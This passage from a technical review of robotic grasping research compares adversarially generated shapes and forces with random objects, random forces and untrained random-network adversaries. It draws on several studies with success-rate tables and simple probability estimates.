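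The gain could also come from variety, because adding deformed copies gives the network more shapes to train on, whether or not the copies are difficult. The abstract describes no control with randomly deformed copies. Such a control would be especially useful here because, with Contact-GraspNet in 2025, random deformation caused most of the drop in performance that the search did.

CrashGen is also less adversarial than the original search, which tests the current policy at every step. CrashGen trains once, on failures recorded earlier, so as the network improves, the generator keeps producing shapes that were hard for the old version, and some of them will have become easy. Goel could make CrashGen target the retrained network by running the slow search on that network for a sample of objects and training CrashGen again on the results. Each round would then take hours for each object in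 the sample and seconds for the others.

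## Random shapes and random forces as the comparison

Most experiments that train a robot to grasp against an adversary don't compare it with a policy trained on random shapes or random forces. Other researchers have trained policies on random variation alone, and their results show how well a robot can grasp without adversarial training.

### Toys assembled at random

In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a grasping network only on unrealistic objects that a program had assembled at random from simple solids. The network proposes grasps, scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. On realistic objects in simulation, its first attempt succeeded 92% of the time. For 96% of the objects, at least one of the first 20 proposals would have worked, so about half of the failures came from picking the wrong proposal. The researchers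 also transferred models trained this way to a physical robot.

*Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea in about 1,000 attempts on a physical robot arm. Each toy has one to five pieces, which can be spheres, cuboids, cylinders or rings of random size. The program turns each new piece at random and puts its centre somewhere inside an earlier piece, so the two always overlap. Of the 250 toys, 103 have only one piece.

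A person steered the robot through 1,500 successful grasps of printed toys, and the policy learned to imitate those grasps. The team printed the toys with the highest success rates in simulation, whereas a shape adversary would have picked those with the lowest.

The robot then tried to grasp 64 YCB household objects, 16 times each. The table compares the policy with two much larger models pretrained on big robot datasets.

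| Policy | Practised on the toys? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues' policy | Yes, and on nothing else | 67% |
| π₀-FAST | No | 62% |
| π₀-FAST | Yes | 77% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 9% |

Practice on random toys raised π₀-FAST's success rate on household objects by 15 percentage points. As the researchers suggest, some of that gain probably came from adapting to the laboratory's robot and lighting, which practice on any objects in the same room would also have allowed. In a second experiment, a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands learned from 500 demonstrations with the toys. It succeeded in 33 of 65 attempts on everyday objects, compared with 17 for π₀-FAST and 12 for OpenVLA-OFT.

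### Why practice on toys transfers

Niu and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to how the network processes the camera image. An ordinary network processes the table, the arm and the background along with the object, so what it learns about grasping can depend on all of them. Their method, detection pooling, first marks the part of the image that the object occupies. It then stops the network from mixing information between that part and the rest, and averages only the object's features.

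In simulation, with the same toys and 2,500 demonstrations, the policy with detection pooling grasped YCB objects in 80% of attempts. Three versions that summarized the image in more common ways succeeded in 41% to 52%. So training on random shapes transferred well only when the network could separate the object from its surroundings.

The study also gives some evidence about which shapes are useful for training. When the team trained policies on toys that all had the same number of pieces, with 250 demonstrations each, two-piece toys led to 44% success on household objects. Toys of three or four pieces led to 23%, and toys of five pieces to 10%. The researchers think this is because most of the test objects have only two or three distinct parts. A program that makes shapes ever more complicated could therefore produce shapes less like the objects a robot has to handle.

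However, close resemblance to a training toy made no clear difference. The policy succeeded in 76% of attempts on the one-third of test objects most similar to a training toy and 82% on the least similar third, with margins of error of about 13 percentage points.

### How many shapes a policy needs

Given enough demonstrations, 15 different toys were sufficient for good transfer. Zhang, Christen and colleagues (2024), in *GraspXL*, found a similar limit with ordinary objects. They used reinforcement learning with 58 objects to train a simulated hand to grasp from a requested direction and at a requested point, then compared this policy with one trained on 500 objects.

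| Test objects | 58 training objects | 500 training objects |
|---|---|---|
| 48 new objects from familiar categories | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 3,993 objects from a wider range | 81.0% | 84.3% |

The researchers conclude that 58 varied objects are enough. That fits the first test, whose categories include mugs, scissors and wine glasses, but in the second test the larger training set reduced failures by about a sixth. With nearly 4,000 test objects, the difference is unlikely to come from which objects were chosen, but it might come from random variation between the two training runs.

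The team suggests that so few objects suffice because each attempt also has a random starting position, approach direction and target point. The policy can therefore practice holding a rim, a handle and a curved side on one mug. It also receives the distance and direction from each finger joint to the nearest part of the surface, so it reacts to local shape, which recurs across objects. Without this information, success on the familiar categories fell to 82%.

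If 442 additional objects raise success by at most 3 points, a much larger gain from adversarial shapes would have to come from their difficulty, or from kinds of variation that ordinary objects lack, rather than from a larger training set alone. Goel's CrashGen, which deforms objects in ways likely to cause failures, might provide either, but the comparison is loose because *GraspXL* uses hands with several fingers and CrashGen was tested with a two-finger gripper.

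### Resisting a force that was absent from training

A policy can learn to withstand pulls without being trained against them. In *Robust Dexterous Grasping of General Objects*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-fingered hand in simulation on only 35 objects. Their system, RobustDexGrasp, keeps adjusting the fingers as they close on and hold the object.

Training has two stages. First, a teacher policy learns by trial and error with complete information about the object's shape and every contact force. Then a student policy learns to grasp using measurements that a physical robot can make, namely the view from a single depth camera and slightly inaccurate joint angles. The student begins by imitating the teacher and gradually switches to trial and error.

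The simulator introduces disturbances only in the second stage. It varies the friction between 0.5 and 0.9, adds errors to the sensor readings and changes how strongly the motors respond to commands. The listed variations do not include pushing or pulling the object.

Weaker motors and lower friction nevertheless prepare the hand for a pull. The controller of each joint produces a turning force of

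$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

where q is the joint's angle, q\* is the angle the policy asks for, and k_p and k_d are the gains that the simulator varies. When the finger is still, the second term is zero, so the squeeze is proportional to k_p. Suppose a finger normally presses with 10 newtons. In training, k_p varies by 10% either way for the hand's joints, so the same command produces between 9 and 11 newtons. Multiplied by the friction, this gives a resistance to sliding of anywhere from 4.5 to 9.9 newtons. A policy that has to hold objects throughout this range learns to leave a margin, which also helps when something pulls on the object.

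The researchers tested the finished policy with an added force of 2.5 newtons, somewhat more than the 2016 shaking adversary could add to a 500 g object. In simulation, the force acted in a random direction at a random point. On the physical robot, a person placed a 250 g weight somewhere on the held object. The comparison method, DexGraspNet, calculates a hand pose in advance and does not adjust it. Each percentage comes from 30 objects in five positions.

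| Method and setting | No added force | 2.5 N force |
|---|---|---|
| RobustDexGrasp, simulation | 95% | 92% |
| DexGraspNet, simulation | 67% | 55% |
| RobustDexGrasp, physical robot | 92% | 84% |
| DexGraspNet, physical robot | 61% | 48% |

RobustDexGrasp's 84% success rate with an added weight is good evidence that the policy can handle a disturbance it never trained on, although the weight doubled its failure rate from 8% to 16%. The table is weaker evidence that a disturbance hurts RobustDexGrasp less than it hurts its rival. On the physical robot, success fell by 8 points for RobustDexGrasp and 13 for its rival, and with 150 attempts per figure, the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

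Zhang and colleagues credit the random gains and friction for the policy's robustness, but they did not train a version without this randomization to check. The policy's ability to tighten a finger when an object slips may matter more. DexGraspNet lacks that ability, so the comparison with it cannot show which of the two matters more.

### Random forces in training

Some researchers do apply random forces to the object during training. Atar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools*, trained a simulated hand to hold tools such as pliers and staplers while opening and closing them. At every step, the simulator changes the force on the hand and tool by a small random amount:

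$$F_t=\mathrm{clip}\big(F_{t-1}+\Delta F_t,\ F_{\min},\ F_{\max}\big)$$

The clip function keeps the force within fixed limits, and the same rule applies to torque. The simulator makes the disturbances stronger as training goes on.

A force that wanders in this way, called a random walk, is a harder test of a grip than a new random push at every step. If each change is typically 0.1 newtons, the force typically drifts by about 1 newton in 100 steps and then keeps pulling in roughly the same direction for some time. Independent pushes of 1 newton largely cancel out, averaging only about 0.1 newtons over 100 steps. The random-push control in Lee and Lee's pole-balancing study had this weakness.

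In simulation, the tool shifted less in the hand under disturbances when the policy had trained with the random walk. The test used the same kind of disturbances as training, so the result shows robustness only to that kind.

The physical trials compared ways of using touch and force sensors. They did not compare training with and without random forces, but they do show that random forces in simulation were not always enough. Without the sensors or practice on the physical hand, the policy succeeded every time with tongs, a stapler and a laparoscopic tool, but only 20% of the time with a surgical clamp and 30% with pliers. With both, it succeeded every time with all five.

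*Mana* (2026), which also concerns tools with moving parts, describes another way to keep random pushes from cancelling out. The simulator applies a random force to the tool and holds it constant for several steps before drawing a new one. The paper calls its force-related variations essential for physical robustness, but these also include random masses, friction and motor errors.

Random disturbances slow learning. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a simulated hand to turn a block, switching off different groups of variations. The policies learned faster in the easier simulations, but training with the variations proved critical when the researchers moved the policies to a physical hand.

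### An adversary that never learns

OpenAI's next project with the same hand included a direct comparison between random disturbances and trained adversaries. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's control policy entirely in simulation. They used automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of a quantity such as friction when the policy does well at the edge of the current range and narrows it when the policy does badly there.

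This method can vary only what the simulator models. To prepare the policy for everything else, the researchers added a random network adversary, a neural network with random weights that never receives any training. It takes in the positions of the fingertips and the position, orientation and face angles of the cube, and it interferes in two ways. The first is to alter the hand's commands:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adv}}$$

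Here a_robot is the action the policy chose, a_adv is the random network's output, and α sets how much the network interferes. The second method applies forces and torques to the cube, scaled to the mass and inertia of each part. Automatic domain randomization adjusts the strength of both.

The network gets new random weights at the start of each attempt and keeps them until the end. Within an attempt, the same position of the hand and cube therefore tends to produce the same interference, much like a sticking joint on a physical hand. The pattern is different in the next attempt.

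Akkaya and colleagues also tried random disturbances and adversaries trained in a zero-sum game. When they tested policies in a different simulation from the one used for training, the untrained networks worked better than either. They acknowledge that a trained adversary is a stronger opponent but believe diversity is what helps a policy transfer. Vinitsky and colleagues seek similar diversity by training populations of adversaries, though domain randomization still scored higher on two of their three robots.

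This comparison is closer to the one that matters here than any in grasping, but the paper gives no figures for it, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was or whether the trained and untrained adversaries were equally strong. The task also differed from grasping, because the hand was turning an object it already held.

The trials on the physical hand don't settle the question either. Over ten attempts at turning a block to a series of target orientations, the average number of successes per attempt rose from 1.4 for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 32 for the one with the widest. All of these policies had trained with the random adversary, so the rise reflects wider variation and longer training rather than the adversary's effect.

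Later work still uses this idea. *DeXtreme* (2022), which also trained a hand to turn a cube, shares one random network across thousands of simulated hands and switches off a different random set of the network's connections for each hand. This saves memory while still giving each hand its own pattern of interference.

### Weaknesses that random disturbances miss

A trained adversary can find weaknesses that random disturbances rarely reveal. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), one robot interfered with another's task. When the interfering robot moved at random, an ordinary policy succeeded about as often as one trained with an adversary, but the ordinary policy's success fell by a further 30% when the robot attacked deliberately.

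In another task from the same paper, turning an object over, the policy trained with an adversary succeeded about 94% of the time under random noise, compared with 82% for the ordinary policy. Training with an adversary therefore also helped against random noise. But the ordinary policy had trained with no disturbance at all, and training it with random noise might have worked as well.

How much an adversary adds should depend on how rare the weaknesses are. Suppose a grasp fails under a share q of all possible pulls. The chance that n random pulls include at least one of them is

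$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Each person in the human adversary study supervised 45 training grasps. If q, the chance that a random pull exposes the weakness, is 5%, then 45 random pulls will expose it at least once 90% of the time. If q is 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. A simulator that runs millions of attempts will find even the rarer weakness many times, but only one training example in a thousand will involve it, so training will do little to correct it.

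Sequences of pushes are harder to find by chance. Suppose an object comes loose only if it is pushed to the left for five steps in a row. If the simulator picks one of six directions at random at each step, the chance of five pushes to the left is (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,776. If it picks a direction once and keeps it for five steps, the chance is 1 in 6. Making random pushes last longer could therefore remove much of a trained adversary's advantage over them.

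Random changes also worked well in Dong and colleagues' bin-picking experiment, where the simulated object jumped to a new place during training as the gripper arrived. When a person moved the physical object during a test, the gripper reached the correct position in 80% of attempts with this training and 30% without it. The weakness was easy to expose because a robot that has stopped tracking the object will miss after almost any jump.

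### Unnecessary is not the same as useless

RobustDexGrasp trained without an adversary and picked up 512 unfamiliar physical objects with a success rate of 94.6%. Good grasping therefore doesn't require training against an adversary, but the result doesn't show how adding one would have affected this policy's success rate.

Comparing different systems can't show whether an adversary helps or hurts. The adversarially trained robot of 2016 succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 94.6% for the later system, but it also had two fingers instead of four, an older network and no way to adjust its grip. The gap reflects all these differences.

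Zhang and colleagues report that most of RobustDexGrasp's remaining failures came from poor depth measurements of thin or small objects, or from finger motors too weak for heavy or slippery ones. An adversary that pulls on held objects can't improve the camera or the motors, but it might still teach the hand to choose grasps that need less force. A policy like the one trained on random toys, which still fails with a third of household objects, has more room to improve.

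None of the grasping studies from 2025 and 2026 described here compares a learned adversary with random disturbances while keeping strength and the amount of data equal. Such a study would first have to define equal strength. If both kinds of disturbance are limited to 5 newtons, an adversary will often pull with the full 5, while random pulls spread evenly between 0 and 5 average 2.5. A grasping policy trained against the adversary might then hold objects better only because it trained on stronger pulls. A fairer design would fix every pull at 5 newtons for the same length of time and let the adversary choose only the direction and timing. A random network could serve as a third opponent.

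The test would also have to be large because good policies now rarely fail. Detecting a rise in success rate from 94.6% to 97% takes about 1,090 independent attempts for each policy, by the formula used for the 2016 study. RobustDexGrasp's physical test included 1,536 attempts, with 512 objects in three positions each, although attempts on the same object are not fully independent.
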